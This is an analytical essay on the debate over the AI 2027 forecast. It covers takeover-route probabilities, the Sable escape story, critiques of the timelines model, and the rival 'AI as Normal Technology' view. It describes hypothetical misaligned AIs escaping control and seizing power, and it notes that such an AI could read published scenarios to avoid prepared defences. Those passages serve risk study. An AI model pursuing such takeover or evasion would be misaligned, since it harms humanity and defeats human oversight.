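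The answer also depends on how much of the story has to come true. Lifland gave Agent-4's particular goals a 10% or 20% chance, but the plot would work with many other goals that conflict with human interests. The AI could also do without neuralese or the biological weapon if it had some substitute. Suppose there are 100 mutually exclusive routes to an AI takeover, each with a 0.3% chance. The chance of a takeover is then 30%, even though any single route is very unlikely. Marcus's calculation covers one route, while Kokotajlo had a much broader outcome in mind when he told Roose in 2024 that there was a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity.

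If, as this defense holds, most of the probability lies in other routes, the details of one route can't show how likely a takeover is, and somebody has to estimate that separately. The ending was also grimmer than its writers' own views, which a reader couldn't guess from the plot. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone after taking over at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take very few of its resources. Many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the ending.

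*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, separates the route from the outcome more firmly. Part of it tells how an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and eventually brings about human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this story as an illustration of how extinction could happen, and claim to know only the outcome. They consider the outcome much easier to predict than the route, just as it is easier to predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner than to predict the moves.

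Finding a mistake in Sable's story therefore doesn't refute their argument. But the story can't support the argument either, so a reader who finds it frightening still has to judge the general reasoning in the rest of the book. In his review, Alexander criticized the story for relying on a sudden leap in ability and for being more dramatic than it needed to be. AI 2027 has smaller, dated steps, so it is easier to prove wrong.

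### Why the most likely story comes too early

Harms called AI 2027 "unrealistically smooth" because wars, scandals and new laws interrupt almost everything in the real world. If three independent shocks each had a 30% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 34%.

Suppose a milestone would arrive in 2027 without any shocks, and that a trade war would delay it by one year, a recession by two and a war over Taiwan by four. These delays are invented to show how shocks move the median.

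| Arrival | Shocks that happen | Chance | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | None | 34% | 34% |
| 2028 | Trade war | 15% | 49% |
| 2029 | Recession | 15% | 64% |
| 2030 | Trade war and recession | 6% | 70% |
| 2031 | Taiwan war | 15% | 85% |
| 2032 | Trade war and Taiwan war | 6% | 91% |
| 2033 | Recession and Taiwan war | 6% | 97% |
| 2034 | All three | 3% | 100% |

The most likely year is still 2027, but the median is 2029. The story without shocks is more than twice as likely as any other in the table, but it still has about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

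Harms noted that a hardware breakthrough could speed up AI, but by less than firm regulation or the collapse of civilization could slow it down. A longer wait also leaves more time for shocks. If takeoff comes in the 2030s, China may well move against Taiwan first for reasons unrelated to AI, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*.

Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to avoid a story without surprises but probably should have included more crazy events. Each one would have been improbable, though, and critics could have used it against the whole scenario. Harms predicted that, for this reason, people would look back on AI 2027 as too fast, and he wished the team had put that warning somewhere more visible than a footnote.

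### What detail is good for

If the exact story is improbable, the detail needs another justification. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gave one in late 2025. It recommends that anyone with a plan for advanced AI write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether governments and companies are following their incentives.

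Vague plans often fail this test. One example is "beat China in an AGI race", which leaves open what the United States would do with its lead. If China could catch up in a year, the United States might sabotage Chinese AI projects, share the technology or just enjoy a year of fast economic growth. Another example is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has to decide whether to shut down Agent-4 while a rival is two months behind, and the threat of lawsuits does little to help it decide.

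The best example comes from the team's own work. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder, they realized that a robust agreement would need technology to verify that both sides were complying, and that much of it did not exist. They added a crash program to develop it, and their policy priorities changed as a result.

The liability example is less convincing because it tests the law against AI 2027's assumptions. Someone more worried about terrorists misusing AI could write a story in which liability works well. The authors accept this and say people could then argue about which story is more plausible. They also admit passing the test doesn't make a policy good. They compare a scenario to the blueprint in a construction bid, which a client should demand but which doesn't guarantee that the bidder deserves the job.

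One reader objected that President Trump's tariffs and export policies don't follow the national interest, so it makes little sense to assume that governments act on their incentives. The reply on the AI Futures Project's blog was that a plan can rely on a leader behaving irrationally as long as it includes an argument that this is likely.

Detail also gives critics something specific to reject. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, for example, predicts that language models will still reason in text instead of neuralese, and that people will broadly agree that they are reaching a plateau. Readers can compare both predictions with AI 2027's. But Lifland was disappointed by how little good work of this kind appeared, given how much attention the scenario received. He found the alternative scenarios less exciting than he had hoped, and some of the criticism he valued most was about the timelines model.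 A commenter on the team's blog reported that the economist Tyler Cowen thought the team should have submitted AI 2027 to a journal, and that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the public argument was the peer review.

The authors admit that stories have several disadvantages. A story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, and adding probabilities would make for awkward sentences, such as "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI." Writing a future down can also make it seem more likely to the writer, an effect psychologists have studied. The authors think the biggest danger may be relying too much on one scenario. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) similarly warns that planners who use a single scenario are more likely to stay attached to their first estimate of a risk.

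One remedy is to write several scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. Officials can test a policy against all five without deciding which is most likely. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend preparing for AGI the way defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, which they would do even if they thought war improbable. A scenario used for this kind of planning only has to be plausible and important. *AI 2027* calls its scenario a best guess, which is a harder standard to meet.

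### Asking underwriters to price the story

Marcus wanted probabilities, and the authors concede that writing a story can make its writers overconfident. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work to address both problems. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often each event would occur and how much damage it would do. The first team combines these estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and writes the next story.

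The idea comes from terrorism insurance. A US government program asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Carpenter and colleagues wrote a similar story about AI, in which a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in them before the system shuts down. Such stories are meant to counter the assumption that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible.

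In their model, the expected yearly loss from one type of catastrophe is λξ, where λ is the number of times it should happen per year and ξ is the average damage. An analyst who writes no scenarios notices such a risk only with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate therefore differs from the underwriters' by

(π − 1)λξ

If a catastrophe is expected once in 100 years and would cost $50 billion, its average cost, λξ, is $500 million a year. If π is 20%, the analyst's estimate is $400 million too low on average.

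The formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' figure, which could also be wrong, so it does not prove that writing scenarios improves estimates. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imaginary catastrophe cannot be checked against reality. They also consider the case where the underwriters are as frightened as the storytellers. The process could then lead a regulator to restrict a technology because of a danger that a less imaginative analyst would have rightly ignored. The process works better if the underwriters are independent and skeptical enough to give an exaggerated story a very low probability.

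Storytellers may also prefer dramatic disasters, and the basic model doesn't account for one disaster setting off another. A misaligned AI could also read the published stories and choose something people had not prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories secret for this reason, though that would make them harder for others to check.

They cite AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* as earlier attempts to anticipate such events, but consider work of this kind far from systematic. With their method, underwriters could try to estimate the chance and cost of Agent-2's theft in AI 2027, since the story describes how the spies get in, how much they take from each server and how long it takes. Underwriters would have much less evidence for estimating human extinction, because no past loss resembles it.

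## The timeline model under examination, June to July 2025

Marcus praised AI 2027's timelines supplement as thoughtful, but other critics ran its code and found that much of the forecast depended on a few guessed numbers. The supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder for its own use. Under its definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic made the estimate in two ways, and the forecasting company FutureSearch contributed its own numbers to one of them.

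### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler model starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives an AI software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, this was 15 minutes. METR also found that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and about every 3.5 months since 2024, though the faster figure comes from few data points. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* defends that line as "a great place for a forecast to start".

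The forecasters then estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs and how fast horizons will grow. The table gives their median estimates, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
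| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that doublings stay the same length | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |

Horizons are measured in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland's ten years is so long because he was allowing for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it timed were competent but often new to the code. He thought a horizon of six months would be enough for real tasks timed against the best engineers.

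Getting from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold takes about 10 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take 45 months and end in December 2028. Lifland's threshold takes just over 16 doublings, or 73 months, ending in 2031. But both forecasters' published medians for this model were 2027. Part of the difference comes from shrinking doubling times, and the rest comes from AI speeding up the research, which the model includes in every run. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. The model raises the speed gradually toward that level. The program repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range, to produce a spread of dates.

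### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the other model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of METR tasks that resemble the work of engineers at AI companies, such as making a training program run faster. Human experts had a median score of 0.66 after eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Using a curve fitted to past scores, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that an AI would reach 1.5, higher than about 95% of human attempts, in 2026.

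An AI that does well on RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job, so the forecasters listed what it would lack and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified coding tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague request, without tests to check the result | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
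| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Adding the medians gives only a rough total, about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. As in the simpler model, AI assistance then shortens the wait. FutureSearch's larger gaps are the main reason its median was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

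All three also gave an overall forecast that allowed for influences outside the models, with medians of 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters explain that they added about a year because governments might intervene, and companies might have setbacks or might not make superhuman coders their top priority.

*Comments on AI 2027* objected early on that this method has a bad record, because people are poor at judging which abilities a job requires and discover new gaps when AI crosses the known ones. One respondent said that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real work, but granted that the field had made this mistake before, for example with chess. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for gaps he hadn't thought of and FutureSearch allowed almost three times as long, but nobody had data to show which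 estimate was right.

### The sloth with an abacus

Suppose the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With the published median of 4.5 months for *T*, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The formula does not include the starting horizon, so a worse AI's horizon would become infinite on the same day. Across the 80% range for *T*, that day is between 25 and 90 months away.

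The first *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The table uses this formula to compare the time needed to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold from two starting points, not counting any speed-up from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

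Peter Johnson, who posts on Reddit as Mambo-12345, found this problem by experiment. When he cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, far too short for any useful task, the most likely date for a superhuman coder hardly changed. The median did move, to 2035, but mainly because slightly fewer than half of the runs used the accelerating curve. Kokotajlo and colleagues summarized his objection as a complaint that even starting from "a sloth with an abacus" would give AGI within a few years.

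Lifland first replied that an eight-year shift in the median hardly showed insensitivity, but he later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. The team admitted it had built the accelerating curve in a "quick-and-dirty way". It argued that nobody should apply the curve to a sloth, because the reasons for expecting acceleration only hold for AIs that can already do fairly long tasks. It also pointed out that the problem affects the benchmarks-and-gaps model much less.

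This is a fair defense of the curve's use in 2025. But Johnson's test also shows that in the accelerating runs, METR's measurement of current AI has little effect on the date, which depends mostly on the initial doubling time of 4.5 months and the 10% reduction with each doubling. The 4.5 months has some support in METR's data, but the 10% was a guess. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the curve would reach infinity in 90 months, and at 20% it would do so in less than two years.

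Johnson also thought the forecast counted the same evidence twice. It cited the recent speed-up in METR's data as a reason to expect doubling times to shrink, then added a speed-up from AI-assisted research, which might already explain the one in the data. Lifland regarded these as different processes, and the forecast's own numbers support him. Jurkovic guessed that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. Since algorithms account for about half of all progress, the total gain would be at most 15%, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to about six months, not 3.5.

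After a call with Johnson, Lifland revised both models. He dated the update May 7, though it appeared on the website only in June, and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change.

| Change | Effect on time-horizon median | Effect on benchmarks-and-gaps median |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns in software research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Acceleration becomes more likely as horizons grow | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
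| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast of growth in the research workforce | None | 4 months later |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | None | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about the 10% figure | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The effects don't add up exactly because each comes from a separate set of random simulations. Overall, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The largest change came from recognizing that software research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, which was unrelated to the infinite horizon. The revised models still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

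### Titotal's critique of the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the supplement. He had written most of it before the revised models appeared, and Lifland checked it for factual errors. He mainly objected that the authors had given a 40–45% chance to one accelerating curve without good reasons for choosing it.

One of their reasons was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion. If an old model waited seven months for release and a new one waits only one, their release dates are six months closer together than their development dates, so progress looks faster than it was. Lifland accepted this and withdrew the argument.

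Another reason was that long tasks resemble one another. Going from one-month projects to two-month projects may take fewer new skills than going from one day to two. Titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks. Lifland kept the argument and thought it was strongest for very long tasks, so in his revised model the acceleration could begin later, once horizons had grown. Titotal found this even stranger, because the recent speed-up in METR's data could hardly be evidence for an acceleration that hadn't started.

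That speed-up was the authors' only evidence from measurements. METR had warned that it might be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. Lifland had become slightly more confident in acceleration after OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models exceeded the steady trend, but two more models can't rule out a one-time gain.

In a later comment, titotal noted that at the far end of the curve, the horizon would grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, with no corresponding jump in computing power, data or staff. Few people would defend that part of the curve, but the problem begins earlier. At Lifland's ten-year threshold, the horizon would be doubling about every 25 days, before counting any help from AI researchers. At Jurkovic's threshold, it would double about every seven weeks, which is easier to believe.

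### Six curves through the same data

Titotal also extended the models' median curves into the past and found that they matched METR's measurements poorly, especially the accelerating curve. He then drew six curves, without endorsing any, that someone could defend with a plausible story about which measurements to trust.

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
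|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The authors' accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's median inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the fast pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| A gentler acceleration that titotal fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

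Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary" and that ideally they would have included several. They thought titotal's gentler curve was less plausible than theirs, but gave only intuition as the reason. They would have liked to test the model more against data, but did not think this was possible for a model that included every important factor. METR had only 11 data points, so titotal was right that the data were not enough to determine which of these curves was correct. The choice depends mainly on whether skill at long tasks generalizes, and neither side had much evidence about that.

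When the model was extended into the past, its formula for AI's contribution to research also implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, well above Jurkovic's own estimate. Lifland and Kokotajlo said they hadn't had time to study this part of the critique and probably wouldn't. In December 2025, the same month the team replaced both models, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note about a bug in this formula. In an example where a superhuman coder speeds up algorithmic progress 8.5-fold, AI halfway to that level should have sped it up 1.87-fold, but the code gave 3.06. The bug had made the median forecast about nine months too early.

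The intended formula never falls below 1, no matter how far back in time it is applied, so it could not have produced the mismatch that titotal noticed. He had found a symptom of the bug six months before the authors announced it, but he blamed the choice of equation.

### Missing uncertainty and misleading graphs

Titotal was surprised that the authors had fixed the 10% figure, one of the most influential numbers in the model, instead of giving it a range. Lifland had already added a range in the revised version, which moved each median by only a month. Choosing 5% or 20% would still change the forecast a lot, but a range around 10% makes some runs earlier and others later, so the median can stay about the same. The starting horizon also had no range, despite the error bars on METR's graph.

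The RE-Bench curve had a similar weakness. To fit it, the forecasters had to assume a maximum score, and they tried values around 2.0. With a maximum of 1.4, an AI would never reach the required 1.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected this criticism because METR's example solutions already scored 1.0 and they had reason to think much higher scores were possible. That is a good reason to reject a very low maximum, but it doesn't establish that the maximum is around 2.0.

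Titotal then discovered that the fitted curve never entered the simulation. The forecasters had typed in their own dates for the 1.5 score. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave a date in 2026. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgment, but agreed that the supplement should have made this clear. (Titotal first called it a falsehood, then apologized after finding the forecasters' dates in a table he had overlooked.)

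The dates also fitted badly with the rest of the model. Titotal calculated that Lifland's median put the 1.5 score about 1.8 years away. By then, the 80% horizon, doubling every 4.5 months, would have grown from 15 minutes to about seven hours, but Lifland's median estimate of the horizon at that point was under three hours. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this analysis and said that perhaps they should have left RE-Bench out.

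The graph that most people saw had problems too. The AI 2027 website showed a single curve rising through METR's data toward a superhuman coder in March 2027, and Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it and compared new AI models with it. But the curve did not come from the timelines model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, two models that would have made the fit look worse. Lifland ran simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, found that the curve did not represent them well, and apologized.

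This part of the critique most damaged the scenario's public reputation. A reader who saw a new AI model land on the curve would naturally have taken it as a success for the forecast, but the curve was only an illustration.

The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They at first thought the critique would not change their overall median much, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would. They gave no figure for titotal's effect on the forecast, and the 15- and 18-month shifts in the revised models had come from Johnson's suggestions.

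### Is a flawed model better than none?

Lifland and Kokotajlo called their forecast "(unfortunately) the world's state-of-the-art" and challenged critics to produce a better one. Lifland argued that forecasting AGI is important, that nobody can do it without intuitive estimates, and that publishing those estimates lets others find mistakes in them. Titotal objected to presenting a rough model as rigorous research, attaching it to a dramatic story, and letting people base life decisions on it, but he didn't object to people building one.

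Thane, a LessWrong commenter, agreed that the authors' intuitions deserved some weight, but thought readers should know that the forecast was based on them. If forecasters choose both the curve and its settings by feel, he wrote, they "might as well draw the graph by hand". He also thought that being the best available forecast was no defense, because the best can still be unreliable. Lifland admitted that he had probably adjusted some inputs to fit what he already believed, though he had tried not to.

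He had hesitated to add a warning about this because some readers might then dismiss the forecast entirely, though he wondered whether his hesitation was motivated reasoning. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". It should have been there from the start, since it helps readers understand how to use the numbers and doesn't make the forecast any worse.

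Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised titotal for reading the code, sharing his own and giving the authors a chance to respond. But he disliked that titotal's title called the models "bad", which he saw as an attempt to lower AI 2027's status. One commenter replied that it was unfair to hold only the critic to this standard, because AI 2027 had used a gripping story and a publicity campaign to raise the status of short timelines. Titotal had admitted that he would have ignored the scenario if it hadn't reached so many people. Mowshowitz concluded that anyone who wants expert scrutiny has to "earn it with views".

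That is a poor substitute for review before publication. The team estimated that it had put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the scenario. It had sent the model to the people who read later drafts of the scenario, but almost none of them looked at it, and nobody raised titotal's objections.

LessWrong user habryka, who had helped with AI 2027, said that critics were taking the model too seriously and that he saw it as a rough check that the story wasn't absurd. Kokotajlo thought this undersold it, and said the team would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible. But the accelerating runs of the time-horizon model were a weak check, because they would have given an early date from almost any starting point. The benchmarks and gaps model was a better check because it could give a later date, as it did when FutureSearch used it and got 2032.

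*The practical value of flawed models* accepts titotal's technical criticisms but rejects his advice to prefer plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. It argues that most people are doing nothing about AI, and that doing nothing is also a bet. Someone who saves a little less or delays having children because of AI 2027 can recover if AI turns out to be slow, but someone who ignores a real risk of mass unemployment may not be able to.

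In AI policy, there may be no plan that works well for both short and long timelines. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might try to work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise could be a poor choice in both cases, so even rough evidence about when AGI might arrive is useful.

This is a good argument for taking short timelines seriously, but it doesn't establish how much weight AI 2027's model should have. Gregory Lewis, commenting on titotal's critique, suggested using a wide range of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving this one very little weight. Another commenter pointed out that a bad model can be worse than none. Its numbers can give a weak conclusion more authority than it deserves, as happened when the economist Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet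 economy would overtake the American one, and when supporters of austerity relied on a paper about government debt that turned out to contain a spreadsheet error.

Other commenters asked what titotal would use instead. He declined to offer a forecast because he thought a precise one would encourage overconfidence. One of them agreed with his advice about robust plans but thought it was hard to follow without some idea of how likely AGI is by, say, 2030. Another proposed reporting ranges, so that a forecaster with no reason to prefer a median of 40 to one of 50 would include both. This would suit the timelines model, because titotal's curves show that reasonable choices lead to dates many years apart.

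### Davies's charge about sources

Oscar Davies made a more serious accusation on the Effective Altruism Forum, that AI 2027 repeatedly misrepresents the research it cites. His example is iterated distillation and amplification, the training loop that leads to Agent-3. AI 2027 introduces it with the claim that "Self-improvement for general intelligence had seen minor successes before" and links to the paper *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

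Davies is right that the citation doesn't support the sentence, because the paper doesn't show self-improvement for general intelligence. It tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. It used a program in place of the human who would break a hard question into easier ones, and said that its experiments don't show whether people could do this for real problems.

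But AI 2027 goes on to say that early versions of the method had worked on "easily verifiable tasks", such as mathematics and coding. It predicts success on more subjective work in 2027 and doesn't claim that the paper has already shown it. A commenter on Davies's post likewise suggested that the authors were clumsily predicting a better version of the result. The example is therefore a careless citation in an explanatory box, and it doesn't establish a pattern of misrepresentation.

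His stronger point is that AI 2027 gives no evidence that AI will learn to judge subjective work by 2027. Marcus had raised much the same issue about an AI's advice on tariffs, and a better citation would not have resolved it.

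## A rival account: AI as Normal Technology, April to November 2025

Critics of the timelines model argued about when AI would automate research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who had argued in 2024 that scaling alone would not lead to AGI, thought this date mattered much less than AI 2027 assumed. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, about two weeks after the scenario. The essay predicted that AI would change the world roughly as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people in control.

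### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its effects on society into stages. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and experiments need expensive computing power |
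| Turning methods into products | An AI code editor | Products must be reliable, and much of what organizations know is not written down |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Companies, professions and laws have to reorganize |

Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely affected productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines, retrained workers and gave them more autonomy.

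Products take longest to develop when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but safety concerns limited how quickly developers could expand each round of driving, and the process took more than two decades. Testing can also mislead developers. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis.

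Even popular products may have little effect at first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to speed up gradually, but they say their argument would hold even if new methods arrived arbitrarily fast, because both benefits and harms come from deployment. AI 2027 places the decisive events inside one company, before wide deployment, a point its authors had already made to Leicht.

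### Intelligence, power and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it. The Ezra Klein Show's 2026 interview with Narayanan took its title, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, from their distinction between intelligence and power.

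The distinction affects how each side would make AI safe. To cause a catastrophe by itself, an AI has to gain a lot of power and then use it against people. AI 2027 doubts that anyone can keep a superhuman AI from gaining power, so it focuses on making sure the AI has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power. They recommend audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each program access only to what it needs. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work.

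Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for tasks where a human adds nothing to what AI can do alone. They admit that chess is one, since a player with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. The dispute is therefore about how many important tasks resemble chess, and they think few do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

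"AI as Normal Technology" favors policies that promote resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, over nonproliferation, which restricts who can have powerful AI. It argues that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and can fail all at once, for example if someone steals a model's weights, as Chinese spies do in AI 2027.

Many of the proposals in "AI as Normal Technology," such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. But its proposals for open models and more competition, which would spread power if AI is normal, could make a superintelligence harder to control. The essay acknowledges this and recommends going ahead cautiously while preparing to change course. It also leaves out military AI, which makes it hard to compare with a scenario about a contest between the United States and China.

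### A worldview instead of a rebuttal

The essay was not a reply to AI 2027, and its publication date depended on a symposium at the Knight Institute. "AI as Normal Technology" says that it aims to state a worldview because answering every argument about superintelligence would have made it several times longer. A worldview here means a set of assumptions, terms and ways of interpreting evidence that support one another.

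In September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why they still would not write a rival scenario. When the AI 2027 team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. When the team then asked about 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to describe those years in detail because they think people's choices could lead to very different futures.

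The guide also explains why a middle ground is hard to find. The two accounts disagree about what causes what, so combining parts of each may lead to contradictions. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about everything. They add that their own view is already moderate, and that comparing AI to electricity would count as skepticism only in Silicon Valley.

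But elsewhere in the guide they say that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument, because the two hardly overlap. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) came close to this middle position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to a reply in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, he agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organizations to adapt. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against that danger, and they rely on resilience to deal with it.

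### Alexander's six objections

Alexander answered the essay for the AI Futures Project team in the summer of 2025, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He wrote that the two sides mainly disagreed about self-improvement. The team expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and expected this to produce AI that could overcome the limits described in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor thought he mostly talked past them, and they declined to answer point by point, but their essay and guide contain responses to much of what he wrote.

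Alexander argued that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but in a study he cited, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but some used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Alexander's argument is stronger when applied to AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their own models. To answer it, Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that AI can't do much harm while it is used only inside a company.

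He also doubted that learning to drive has to take two decades, since teenagers do it in months. He thought people learn more from each example, and saw no reason why AI could not catch up. A commenter who had taught motorcycling replied that this might not be the whole explanation. Beginners correctly start a corner by briefly turning the handlebars away from the turn, without anyone telling them to, so evolution may have supplied much of the skill. Learning more from each example also can't shorten a drug trial in which doctors have to wait years to see what happens to patients. But AI research doesn't require trials on patients, so this limit does little to slow the takeoff in AI 2027.

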